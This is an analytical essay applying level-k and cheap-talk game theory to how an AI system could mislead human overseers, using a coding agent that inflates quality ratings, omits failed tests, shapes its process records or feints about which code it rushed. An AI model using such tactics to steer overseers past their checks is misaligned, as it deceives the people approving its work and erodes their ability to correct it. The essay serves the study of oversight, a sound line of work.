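# Level-k models of how AI systems could mislead human overseers who reason less deeply

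## Senders, receivers and levels of reasoning

Level-k theory belongs to behavioural game theory, the part of economics that models how people actually play strategic games. It describes people who take only a few steps of reasoning about what others will do. Economists have used it to explain why people believe messages from parties whose interests differ from their own. It is also relevant to a newer situation, in which an AI system does a piece of work, reports on it, and waits for a person to approve it.

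For example, a coding system might rewrite part of a company's payment software, rate the quality of the new code from 1 to 10 and send the rating to an engineer. The engineer then decides how widely to release the code, on a scale from 1 (a tenth of customers) to 10 (all of them). In the models' terms, the system is the sender, the engineer is the receiver, the rating is the message and the release decision is the action. The system has information the engineer lacks, such as which tests it skipped, and the action matters to both. The best release for the engineer is the one that matches the code's true quality, but the system's objective may favour a somewhat wider release, perhaps because its training rewarded approval. When applied to the system, "wants" and "prefers" are shorthand for whatever objective its behaviour serves, and the models don't require it to have an inner life.

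### Cheap talk and equilibrium

A message is cheap talk if it is free to send and binds nobody. The rating comes close, since a 9 takes no more effort to produce than a 4. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a better-informed sender messages a receiver whose action determines how both fare.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player expects the other to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, points out that equilibrium combines two assumptions of very different strength: that each player decides rationally, and that the players' beliefs about one another are already correct. The second is much harder to accept when people face a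 new situation.

Suppose the system and the engineer have opposed interests, so that whatever helps one hurts the other. If the ratings carried information, the engineer would use it to raise her payoff, which would lower the system's. The system would then do better by sending ratings that carry no information, so no equilibrium can contain informative ratings. In equilibrium, the engineer ignores the ratings and decides based on what she already knew, so she isn't fooled.

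Most reporting relationships involve a milder conflict than complete opposition. Models usually represent this conflict as a bias, b, which is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

For example, suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal action, and b is 0.1. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the engineer responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. The cutoff must be 0.3 because the system's ideal release for code of exactly that quality is 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. If the engineer believed more precise reports, the system would overstate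 quality, and she would have to stop relying on them. As the bias grows, the intervals get coarser, until the system's messages convey nothing about quality.

In this equilibrium the engineer gets less detail, but her beliefs are right on average. The equilibrium therefore does not easily explain successful deception, which Crawford notes is common even between outright enemies.

### Counting the steps

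Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, surveyed the experiments and reported that people's initial responses to a game often depart from equilibrium in systematic ways, and that level-k models often predict these responses better than equilibrium does. This may not hold for later play, because people who repeat the same game enough times can learn to play the equilibrium without much thought.

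The level-k model assumes that players choose rationally given their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. Each player starts from a naive model of the other player, called level 0, and reasons up from it through a few rounds of best responses. In games without messages, the level-0 player usually picks at random. In games with messages, Crawford defines level 0 by literal meaning, so a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes every message. He argues that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, work out what it says before they think about motives. He bases this on intuition and on evidence he calls limited.

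A level-k sender, for k of 1 or more, best responds to a level-(k−1) receiver, and a level-k receiver best responds to a level-k sender. The table applies these definitions to the ratings, using Crawford's rules for an exaggeration game of this kind. S is the true quality, M is the message and A is the action. The bias is 1, and the rules ignore the ends of the scale.

| Level | Sender's rule | Rating sent for code of quality 4 | Receiver's rule | Release chosen on reading a 7 |
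|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth: M = S | 4 | Believes: A = M | 7 |
| 1 | Expects belief, adds b: M = S + b | 5 | Expects that, subtracts b: A = M − b | 6 |
| 2 | Expects a discount of b, adds 2b: M = S + 2b | 6 | Subtracts 2b: A = M − 2b | 5 |
| 3 | Expects a discount of 2b, adds 3b: M = S + 3b | 7 | Subtracts 3b: A = M − 3b | 4 |

Everyone above level 0 in this table is rational in the ordinary sense. A level-1 receiver understands the game, knows the bias and does her arithmetic correctly. She goes wrong only when she is mistaken about how the sender reasons. The depth gap measures this mismatch as the number of steps further the sender reasons than the receiver in a given interaction. When a level-2 sender meets a level-2 receiver, the gap is zero, and the engineer correctly reads a 6 as meaning 4.

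The numbering of levels is a convention that varies between authors. In Crawford's example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming waits in ambush along a road and lights campfires there. The fleeing Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road, and runs into the ambush. Crawford suggests that Kongming was at level 3 and Cao Cao at level 2, because he counts a receiver's belief in a truthful sender as one step of reasoning. The table puts a believing receiver at level 0, so Cao Cao, who does the opposite of what the message suggests, is a level-1 receiver and Kongming is a level-2 sender. Kongming is one level above Cao Cao in both numberings, and the outcome depends on that gap.

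A level-3 player is certain that everybody else is at level 2, which is an odd belief to hold. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a model in which a player who takes k steps instead responds to a mix of all the lower types, from 0 to k−1, and gets their relative proportions right. The player's only remaining mistake is overconfidence, in that she overlooks people who take as many steps as she does or more. The share of people taking k steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, whose single parameter τ is the average number of steps.

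The main test was a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but laboratory groups average between 20 and 35. Random players average 50, so a one-step player picks 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else picks 33, so she picks 22. A two-step player in the cognitive hierarchy, with τ at 1.5, thinks 40% of the others pick randomly and 60% pick 33, so she picks about 27.

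Across 24 data sets from this game, the median estimate of τ was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 accounted for results in nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a working figure. Taken literally, a τ of 1.5 means about 22% of people do no strategic thinking, a third take one step, a quarter take two, and fewer than a fifth take more than two.

I would not apply the average of 1.5 steps directly to people who read reports, because those steps start from random play, while the table starts from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. The average therefore does not mean that an engineer subtracts 1.5 times the bias from each rating.

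In the reporting problem, the choice between the two models changes how much the sender exaggerates but not in which direction. With squared losses, a two-step sender who expects 40% of readers to believe the report and 60% to subtract b from it would add 1.6b, rather than the 2b shown in the table. Camerer and colleagues prefer their own model because its players' beliefs get closer to the truth as they reason through more steps, while in the simpler model their beliefs get further from it. They concede that the simpler model fits the data about as well.

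### Depth, knowledge and skill with words

An AI system can have the better of its overseer in several ways, and only one of them is depth.

The coding system may know more than the engineer, because it has a record of every test it ran and the engineer does not. The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model has the same advantage. It knows the facts while the receiver knows only the probabilities, yet the receiver is still right on average. Superior knowledge makes a misleading report possible, but it does not make the sender reason more deeply than the receiver.

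It may also write better, and a fluent, well-organised summary can win approval that the same content in clumsy prose would not. The models can't represent this, since their messages are labels with no style. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves that shuffling the labels in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game gives another equilibrium, provided the receiver's responses move with them. So if eloquence sways the engineer, the cause is outside the theory, and level-k reasoning won't correct it.

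The sender's remaining advantage is that it reasons more deeply than the engineer. It predicts how the engineer will treat a rating and picks the rating accordingly. Researchers have long studied how artificial agents can predict other agents in this way. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) define a model of another agent as a function that takes the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goals. They trace part of this research to game-playing programs. The standard chess program planned against a flawless opponent, and researchers realised that a program could do better if it knew a real player's limitations.

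Recursive reasoning, of the "I believe that you believe" kind, is only one method in their survey. Another counts how often the other agent has taken each action in the past. A system that used such counts could end up one step ahead of an engineer without anything resembling a train of thought about her. A level therefore describes what a player's behaviour is a best response to, but is little evidence of how the player arrived at that behaviour.

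In practice, a system can have some of these advantages without the others. It could know far more than its overseer, write far better, and still send the true rating every time, which would make it a level-0 sender. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), similarly lists perception, planning and performing as separate capabilities that deception requires. These capabilities match the advantages only loosely, since "perception" includes a system's grasp of its own situation, but planning is the closest to depth of reasoning. So a test showing that a model is persuasive, or better informed than its users, does not show that it reasons more deeply than they do.

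### Lying, deceiving and intent

Sobel's definitions of lying and deception are more useful for AI systems than the everyday notion of deception. The everyday notion implies a wish to deceive, and nobody has a settled way to tell whether a model has intentions. In Sobel's definitions, a message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that meaning to be false, whether or not anyone believes the message or suffers from it. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

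"Further from the truth" has an exact sense. Write μ(·|m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m, and let θ be the true state. Then m is deceptive if there is some other message n, one that leaves θ at least possible in her eyes, for which

μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. The beliefs after m are those after n, watered down with error. Suppose the payment code is faulty. A full report would leave the engineer 60% sure of a fault, and the report she gets leaves her 30% sure. The second belief is an even mixture of the first and a flat conviction that the code is sound, so the report deceives. Sobel does describe deception informally as a "deliberate attempt", but the formal condition contains no test of intent.

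A sender can lie without deceiving anyone. A level-1 sender who rates quality-4 code as a 5 is lying, but if the engineer subtracts 1, she recovers the true rating. Sobel's examples are the inflated claims of sellers and letters of recommendation, which everyone discounts. A sender can also deceive by telling the truth, as Kongming did with his campfires. A receiver who ignores all messages cannot be deceived, but she learns nothing.

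In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) also set aside the literal truth of statements. They measure deception by the listener's regret, meaning whether she would have been better off without the conversation. "Better off" can refer to the accuracy of her beliefs, the results of her actions, or both. Fifty people rated how deceptive a set of short dialogues was, and in all three scenarios their ratings correlated more strongly with the belief measure than with the outcome measure (0.67 against 0.34 for a house sale). The combined measure had the strongest correlation, though it reached only 0.37 for a nutrition consultation.

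I think the outcome measure is the wrong one for oversight, because an honest report can, by bad luck, lead to a worse decision without deceiving anyone. In the two-message equilibrium above, if the code's quality is 0.31, the honest report is "above 0.3" and the engineer chooses a release of 0.65. With no report, she would have chosen 0.5, which is closer to 0.31.

Whether a report counts as deceptive also depends on the baseline. A report that admits two of three known failures leaves the engineer better informed than silence would, so it isn't deceptive when the baseline is her earlier beliefs. Sobel compares it with a report that lists all three failures, and by that standard it is deceptive. His standard is the better one for someone who has to approve the work.

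Sobel's condition does not distinguish deception from error, but the survey by Chen and colleagues offers a way to do so. They call a signal from an AI system deceptive if the receiver's resulting belief differs from the system's own, her action is a reasonable response to that belief, and the action brings the system an actual or potential gain. To exclude hallucination (fabricated output that serves no purpose), they also look for a pattern in which the signal recurs in similar situations, becomes more likely as the system gains more from it, and demonstrably influences the receiver. Their definition avoids intention, but it still depends on what the system believes, which is not much easier to observe. One can replace that with the information the system had.

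As a working definition, an AI system deceives an overseer when its reports regularly leave her beliefs further from what its information supports than other reports it could have sent, in a direction that moves her action towards the system's objective. A system that regularly leaves out failed tests whenever approval is at stake is therefore deceiving her, even if every sentence in its reports is true and no part of the system intended to mislead. An invented test result that appears only once and doesn't advance the objective counts as an error instead.

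## How a sender one step ahead misleads readers who believe or discount

Whether a report misleads a reader depends on her rule for interpreting it. A believer takes every message at face value, like an overseer who releases code as widely as the system's rating suggests. A discounter subtracts a fixed amount from every message, like an overseer who thinks the system is overconfident and always lowers its stated confidence by 20 points. If the sender knows the discounter's rule, the discount protects her much less than it seems to.

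### The exaggeration game

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, shrank Crawford and Sobel's model to a game on a five-point scale. The sender sees the state S, a whole number from 1 to 5, and sends a message M from the same range. The receiver sees M but not S, and chooses an action A from 1 to 5. All five states are equally likely, both players know the bias b, and the payoffs in points are:

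Receiver: 110 − 20|S − A|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 20|S + b − A|^1.4

The receiver wants A = S and the sender wants A = S + b. Neither formula contains M, so the message matters only if it changes the receiver's action. A player earns 110 points if the action is exactly what that player wants, and 90, 57 or 17 points if it is one, two or three steps away. If it is four steps away, the player loses 29 points.

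Analysts at the bank Merrill Lynch also used a five-point scale to rate shares during the technology bubble, with 1 for "buy" and 5 for "sell". The US securities regulator alleged that they inflated ratings to win business from the companies they rated, and that one of them, Henry Blodget, gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. Crawford uses the case as his example of puffery, which is exaggeration between parties whose interests mostly agree. Analyst and investor both want the investor to buy on good news and sell on bad, but the analyst wants somewhat more buying than the facts support.

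As with the coding system's ratings, a level-k sender reports S + kb and a level-k receiver chooses M − kb. A believer is therefore at level 0, and a discounter who subtracts b is at level 1.

Suppose the system has written code of quality 2 and the bias is 1, so the system does best if the engineer releases at 3. If she is a believer, it reports a 3 and she releases at 3. If she subtracts 1 from every rating, it reports a 4 and she still releases at 3. Either way she earns 90 points instead of 110, while the system gets its full 110.

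More generally, suppose the sender guesses that the receiver is at level g when she is really at level k. It reports S + (g + 1)b, which would move a level-g receiver to S + b. She subtracts kb, so she chooses

A = S + (g + 1)b − kb = S + (g − k + 1)b.

If the guess is right (g = k), she ends up at S + b, where the sender wants her. If the guess is one level too low, the exaggeration and the discount cancel and she gets the truth. If it is two levels too low, she ends up at S − b and undervalues the work. If it is one level too high, she ends up at S + 2b, further than the sender wanted.

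The receiver's level appears in the formula only through the difference g − k. A level-5 receiver whose level the sender has guessed correctly therefore does just as badly as a believer facing a level-1 sender. The table shows the receiver's points for a bias of 1, ignoring the ends of the scale.

| Receiver's rule | Sender adds 0 | Sender adds 1 | Sender adds 2 | Sender adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
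| Believes | 110 | 90 | 57 | 17 |
| Subtracts 1 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 57 |
| Subtracts 2 | 57 | 90 | 110 | 90 |

A sender who knows the receiver's rule adds one more than the receiver subtracts, which leaves the receiver with 90 points in every row. The discount helps against a sender who always adds 1, but it hurts when the sender is honest, as the first column shows. An engineer who subtracts 1 from truthful ratings loses as much as one who believes ratings that are 1 too high.

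A fixed discount fails against an informed sender because it only relabels the scale. The engineer who subtracts 1 treats a 4 the way a believer treats a 3, so the system can still get a release of 3 by sending a 4. Halving every stated confidence would fail in the same way, as would any other fixed rule under which some message still leads to the action the sender wants. The sender could find the rule by reasoning or by trial and error.

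### Where the scale runs out

The escalation stops at 5, the highest possible report. The next table shows what each level of sender reports in states 1 to 5, as Wang and colleagues worked it out.

| Sender | Messages in states 1 to 5, b = 1 | Messages in states 1 to 5, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Level 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Level 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
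| Level 3 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

With each extra step of reasoning, the sender gives the top message in more states. With a bias of 2, a level-3 sender reports 5 whatever the state. The report then contains no information, and the receiver's best choice is 3, the middle of the scale. This is also the only equilibrium at that bias. With a bias of 1, the worst state still produces a different message from the other four, which is again the most informative equilibrium. In this game, the players reach equilibrium after three steps of reasoning.

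The simple subtraction rule also fails for the highest message. When the bias is 1, level-2 senders report 5 in states 3, 4 and 5, so a level-2 receiver who sees a 5 should choose the middle state, 4, rather than 3. A discounter doesn't make this correction, since by definition she subtracts the same amount from every message.

With a bias of 1, a believer whose rule the sender knows earns 94 points on average over the five states, and so does a discounter who subtracts 1. Someone who ignores the reports and always chooses 3 earns about 81, so at this bias even exaggerated reports are worth reading.

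With a bias of 2, the believer's average drops to 74 points, less than the 81 she would earn by ignoring the sender. A discounter who subtracts 2 never chooses above 3, because the highest message is 5. The sender's best plan is then to report 5 in every state, and the discounter chooses 3 every time. She avoids the believer's losses but earns 81 points, the same as with no reports.

Stated confidence cannot exceed 100%. Suppose an overseer always subtracts 20 points from the confidence a system states, and approves any work that still rates 75% or more. If the system's objective favours approval, it gains by stating at least 95% for everything. The overseer can then no longer tell its solid work from its guesses.

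### What players did in the laboratory

Wang and colleagues recruited 60 students at Caltech. In the main version of the experiment, 36 of them played 45 rounds in groups of six, keeping the same role but changing partners. The bias was 0 in about a fifth of rounds and 1 or 2 in the rest. The instructions described the game in abstract terms and did not mention deception. Some senders wore an eyetracker that recorded where they were looking on the screen every 4 milliseconds, and ten of these senders produced usable data.

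Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment without eyetracking on 118 students in Taiwan. The students played 20 rounds, then up to 40 rounds of a simpler game with three states, in which a bias of 1 is already enough to make messages uninformative in equilibrium.

The table gives the results of both studies. A correlation of 1 between state and message means the message reveals the state perfectly, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The three-state game has a maximum payoff of 100 rather than 110.

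| Game | Bias | State–message correlation | Message–action correlation | State–action correlation | State–action correlation in equilibrium | Receiver's average points | Receiver's points in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1 | 101.3 | 110 |
| Original | 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Original | 2 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
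| Replication | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 109.1 | 110 |
| Replication | 1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 88.7 | 91.4 |
| Replication | 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Three states | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Three states | 1 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0 | 75.9 | 80.8 |

(The original paper gives the equilibrium correlation at a bias of 1 as 0.65, which Hsieh and Wang correct to 0.71. Both numbers can be right. After a high message, actions 3 and 4 are equally good for the receiver, and the correlation is 0.71 if all receivers choose the same one and 0.65 if they split evenly.)

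As Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But they still contained some information when the theory predicted none, which economists call overcommunication. In these data, overcommunication appears only where the conflict is large. At a bias of 1 in the five-state game, actions tracked the state less closely than they would have in equilibrium.

The extra information did not increase the receivers' earnings. At a bias of 2, receivers in the original experiment earned 80.6 points, but they would have earned about 80.8 by ignoring every message and choosing 3. In the replication, and in the three-state game with a bias of 1, they earned less than they could have expected from ignoring the messages. The messages contained some information, but receivers relied on them more than that information justified.

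Cai and Wang (2003) had found the same pattern in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which reached a journal in 2006. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the receiver could choose any whole number from 1 to 9, and the bias went up to 4. Overcommunication persisted when they changed how steeply payoffs fell, restricted the messages, or gave senders only a noisy signal of the state, and it showed no clear decline over 31 rounds.

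Both simple reading rules can do badly, as one of their results shows. At a bias of 4, equilibrium messages carry no information, so a message of 5 should leave all five states equally likely. But the state was 1 in 44% of the cases with that message and 7 or 9 in only 11%, and it averaged 3.25. A believer would choose 5, and a discounter who subtracts the bias would choose 1. With these frequencies and the study's payoff formula, the believer earns about 70 points on average and the discounter about 69, while a receiver who chooses 3 earns about 80.

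Subtracting a fixed amount from every report wasn't the best rule in Wang and colleagues' experiment either. They calculated how a sophisticated receiver, who knows how the senders actually behave, should respond. At a bias of 2, she should choose 3 after a report of 5 and 2 after any lower report, so she only needs to know whether the sender reported the maximum.

### Who was a step ahead

Classifying players by level is less precise than the theory suggests. Wang and colleagues list 17 senders for the main version of their experiment: one at level 0, four at level 1, three at level 2, four who played the equilibrium strategy, four who were sophisticated, and one who fitted no type. The percentages in their text (18% at level 0, 25% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 14% sophisticated and 18% equilibrium) differ from this list. They are closer to the combined results of the main version and a second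 one, in which the same two people played together throughout. A third of the senders in the second version were at level 0, which the researchers attribute to the repeated relationship.

Hsieh and Wang had 59 senders and allowed for only three types. In the five-state game, they put 14% at level 0, 39% at level 1 and 47% at level 2. They did not try to separate level-2 senders from sophisticated ones, because the two send different messages only when the bias is 2 and the state is 1, which happens once or twice in each sender's 20 rounds.

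When the same people moved to the three-state game, the share at level 2 rose to 63%. Of the 59 senders, 18 moved up a level, 35 stayed at the same level and 6 moved down. Hsieh and Wang suggest that people expect more sophisticated opponents in a simpler game, so they reason a step further. Practice could also explain part of the rise, because the three-state game always came second. However, senders showed little learning within either game.

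On the whole, exaggeration in these experiments did not push receivers towards the senders' goals. Hsieh and Wang published the full counts for the three-state game, which cover 1,542 rounds with a bias of 1. The state averaged 1.96 and the receivers' actions averaged 1.86, so receivers were slightly too sceptical on average. Senders reported the maximum, 3, in 1,105 of these rounds, and the report was true 37% of the time. Receivers believed it 18% of the time and mostly chose 2, which was the best response. Senders also earned 56 points, less than the 64 they would have earned in equilibrium.

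Cai and Wang offer an explanation for a similar puzzle in their own data, where average payoffs were close to equilibrium even though individual players did not use equilibrium strategies. They could match about 75% of their subjects to one of the types. Because the experiment paired people at random, a given sender would be a step ahead of one receiver and a step behind the next, so gains and losses tended to cancel out. A sender can profit regularly only if it is regularly one step ahead. Randomly paired students from the same university don't produce such a consistent gap, so these experiments support the individual parts of the mechanism better than its overall effect.

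### What eye movements revealed

Eyetracking gives independent evidence that senders reason in levels, because it shows which payoffs they looked at before choosing a message. A level-1 sender has to consider what happens if the receiver chooses S or S + b, and a level-2 sender also has to consider S + 2b. Wang and colleagues classified six of the tracked senders as level 1 or level 2 from their messages alone, and for five of them, the eye movements fitted that level better than any other.

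Senders also spent about five times as long on payoffs for the true state as on payoffs for each of the other states. A receiver doesn't know the state and has to consider all five, so this suggests that senders had trouble putting themselves in her position.

It also means that where senders looked helped reveal the state. Wang and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted the state from the message and from the rows of the payoff table where the sender had looked longest. If a sender reported a 4 but had mostly studied the row for state 2, the model could predict a 2. They fitted the model on two-thirds of the rounds and tested it on the rest. With a bias of 1, the model got the state wrong 29% of the time, while receivers chose the wrong action 59% of the time. With a bias of 2, the figures were 38% and 78%.

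A receiver who acted on these predictions would have earned 101.7 points instead of 87.5 at a bias of 1, and 98.0 instead of 80.9 at a bias of 2. These are gains of 16% and 21%, or about 60% of the distance to a perfect score. The predictions also used eyetracking data that the receivers never saw, so the receivers could not have made these gains from the messages alone. The senders didn't know that anyone would use their eye movements this way, and Wang and colleagues warn that senders who knew could look at misleading rows on purpose.

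The comparable information for an overseer would be a record of how the system produced its report, such as which test results it consulted. The same warning applies if the system's objective gives it a reason to shape that record.

### Noise, habit and guilt

Limited reasoning isn't the only explanation for these results. Cai and Wang also found that a model called quantal response equilibrium fitted their communication data well. In this model, players have correct beliefs about each other but make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

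Mistakes of this kind can make messages informative even if nobody is trying to be honest. Suppose the bias is 2 and receivers choose 3 after a message of 5 and 2 after any lower message. A sender who carelessly sends a low message loses 20 points in state 1 and 51 points in state 5. Senders will therefore make this mistake more often in state 1, and low messages will tend to come from low states.

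Hsieh and Wang's counts for the three-state game show this pattern. With a bias of 1, senders reported less than the maximum 44% of the time in state 1, but only 17% of the time in state 3. Level-k reasoning can explain the 44%, because level-0 and level-1 senders report less than 3 in state 1, but every level reports 3 in state 3, so the 17% must come from noise.

Noise alone also doesn't explain why eye movements matched the levels that researchers had inferred from messages. Wang and colleagues' estimates combine levels and noise by assuming that each sender follows one type in most rounds and makes mistakes in the others. The difference matters for oversight because a sender who is a step ahead can rely on the reader expecting too little exaggeration. A reader in the pure noise model still makes errors, but she has correct beliefs about how the sender behaves, so the sender can't rely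 on this.

A simpler possibility is that senders exaggerate out of habit. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, which summarises 25 years of this research, describes senders as naively adding an amount to the true state, which isn't strategically stable. A discounter does well against a habitual exaggerator if her discount matches the amount it adds. She loses again once the sender starts adjusting for her discount, and she can't tell from a single report whether it has.

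Guilt could also keep senders closer to the truth than their payoffs alone would. Wang and colleagues found that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. Pupils widen with both emotional arousal and mental effort, so this could reflect either guilt or the effort of working out how much to exaggerate. If guilt were restraining senders, those who attended more to the receiver's payoffs should have lied less, but at a bias of 2 they lied more. Their messages were an average of 0.88 away from the truth, compared with 0.71 for the other senders.

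Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested these explanations more directly with 240 students in Hong Kong. Two-thirds of the students played in teams of two. Before each decision, teammates told each other in writing what they expected the other side to do and what they thought their team should do. The computer then picked one teammate's choice at random, so both had a reason to explain their real thinking. In one game, a sender saw a colour, blue or green, and reported on it to a receiver. The two sides wanted the same thing only if the colour was blue.

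The researchers also told players whether each round would count towards their opponents' pay. Players were no more honest in rounds that counted, which suggests that they weren't holding back from deception out of concern for their opponents. Each student also rolled two virtual dice and reported the lower number, with higher reports earning more. Honesty in this task, which had no opponent, did little to predict honesty in the games.

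Most truthful senders in the colour game told the truth because they expected honesty to benefit them, given how they thought receivers would respond. Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. Students played each game only twice and got no feedback between rounds, so the result describes how people reason in an unfamiliar situation. It also suggests that how a receiver interprets reports affects how honest they are, because senders choose what to report by predicting her interpretation.

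## When careful overseers protect careless ones

A sender who knows what rule a reader follows can steer her, but many reports go to readers whose rules the sender doesn't know. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003), prompted by the Allies' feint at Calais before the D-Day landings in Normandy, models this situation. In the model, some readers follow simple rules, while others know how common each kind of sender is and respond optimally. Readers who are careful in this sense also protect the careless ones if there are enough of them, and otherwise protect only themselves.

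### One check, two places to look

In this model, the sender announces what it intends to do. Suppose the coding system will rush one of two parts of the company's software, payments or search, and the engineer has time to check only one. The system first says which part it intends to rush. Then the system chooses which part to rush and the engineer chooses which part to check, without either seeing the other's choice.

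If she checks the rushed part, she and the system both get 0. If she misses it, she loses 1 point for search or *a* points for payments, and the system gains the same amount. Payments matter more, so *a* is greater than 1.

| | Engineer checks payments | Engineer checks search |
|---|---|---|
| System rushes payments | 0, 0 | a, −a |
| System rushes search | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Because the two sides have completely opposed interests, the engineer ignores the announcement in the standard equilibrium. The system rushes payments with probability 1/(1 + a), and she checks search with the same probability, which is 42% when a is 1.4. Rushing payments then earns the system 1.4 × 0.42 on average, and rushing search earns it 1 × 0.58. Both come to 0.58, or a/(1 + a), which is the standard payoff.

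### Why a very wary reader behaves like a trusting one

Level-k reasoning works differently here than in the exaggeration game, because there are only two things to say and two things to do.

| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes: checks the part the system named |
| 1 | Expects belief, so lies | Expects a lie, so checks the other part |
| 2 | Expects inversion, so tells the truth | Expects the truth, so believes |
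| 3 | Expects belief, so lies | Expects a lie, so inverts |

The pattern repeats every two levels, so Crawford needs only two groups of simple senders, truthtellers (even levels) and liars (odd levels), and two groups of simple receivers, believers (even levels) and inverters (odd levels).

Suppose the system is a level-1 liar that names search and rushes payments. A believer checks search and loses 1.4 points. A level-1 receiver checks payments and loses nothing. A level-2 receiver has thought more about the system's motives than either of them. She decides that it expects her to distrust it and is therefore telling the truth, so she checks search and also loses 1.4 points.

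In the exaggeration game, each extra step of suspicion lowers the receiver's action a little, so excessive suspicion produces a different mistake from excessive trust. But with two options, the second step of suspicion cancels the first. An engineer who is far too wary then makes the same choices as one who is far too trusting, so we can't tell from her choices alone which she is.

Every simple sender rushes payments, whatever it announces. It expects its message to send the engineer to the wrong part, so it chooses the larger prize. Crawford assumes that level-0 truthtellers also rush payments. Truthtellers therefore always name payments, and liars always name search. If all senders were simple, an engineer could ignore the announcement, check payments every time and lose nothing.

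### What a Sophisticated sender does

Crawford adds a Sophisticated type on each side. These players know what share of the other side belongs to each type, but not which type they are facing. They also take account of one another. Because simple senders use both messages, a Sophisticated sender's message never reveals that it is Sophisticated. It looks like a truthteller if it names payments and like a liar if it names search.

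Let r_b, r_i and r_s be the shares of believers, inverters and Sophisticated receivers, and let s_l, s_t and s_s be the shares of liars, truthtellers and Sophisticated senders. Suppose believers outnumber inverters, and Sophisticated receivers always check payments. A Sophisticated sender then has two plans worth considering:

- It can name search and rush payments. Only believers miss this, so it earns a × r_b.
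- It can name payments and rush search. Believers and Sophisticated receivers both miss this, so it earns r_b + r_s.

The first plan wins a larger prize from fewer people. Since the three shares add up to 1, it yields more when a × r_b + r_i is greater than 1. If inverters outnumber believers, the sender uses the same plans with the messages swapped, and r_b and r_i change places in the condition. In either case, the sender aims its message at the more common simple type.

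When Sophisticated senders follow the first plan, every sender rushes payments. Sophisticated receivers check payments every time and lose nothing, while each believer loses a × (s_l + s_s) on average.

The second plan is Crawford's explanation of the Calais feint. It requires Sophisticated receivers to keep checking payments even though they know some senders are rushing search. They do so when Sophisticated senders are rare enough (*s_s* < *a* × *s_t*), because losing 1 point to a few of them is better than losing *a* points to the more numerous truthtellers. In slides for *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2001) gives an example where *a* is 1.4, with three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truthteller. The feint is then an equilibrium if believers make up less than 58% of receivers and Sophisticated senders less than 26% of senders.

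Under either plan, Sophisticated players do better than the simple players on their own side. The careful receivers protect only themselves.

### Three populations of overseers

The result changes when Sophisticated players are common on both sides. Suppose a is 1.4, and senders are 90% Sophisticated, 5% liars and 5% truthtellers. The table shows average points per report for three populations of receivers.

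| Believers / inverters / Sophisticated | Sophisticated sender gains | Believer loses | Inverter loses | Sophisticated receiver loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 45% / 15% / 40% | 0.63 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the first population, the first plan is better because 1.4 × 0.70 + 0.20 is 1.18. The sender earns 1.4 × 0.70, or 0.98. A believer loses 1.4 points to every liar and Sophisticated sender. They make up 95% of the senders she meets, so she loses 1.33 points on average.

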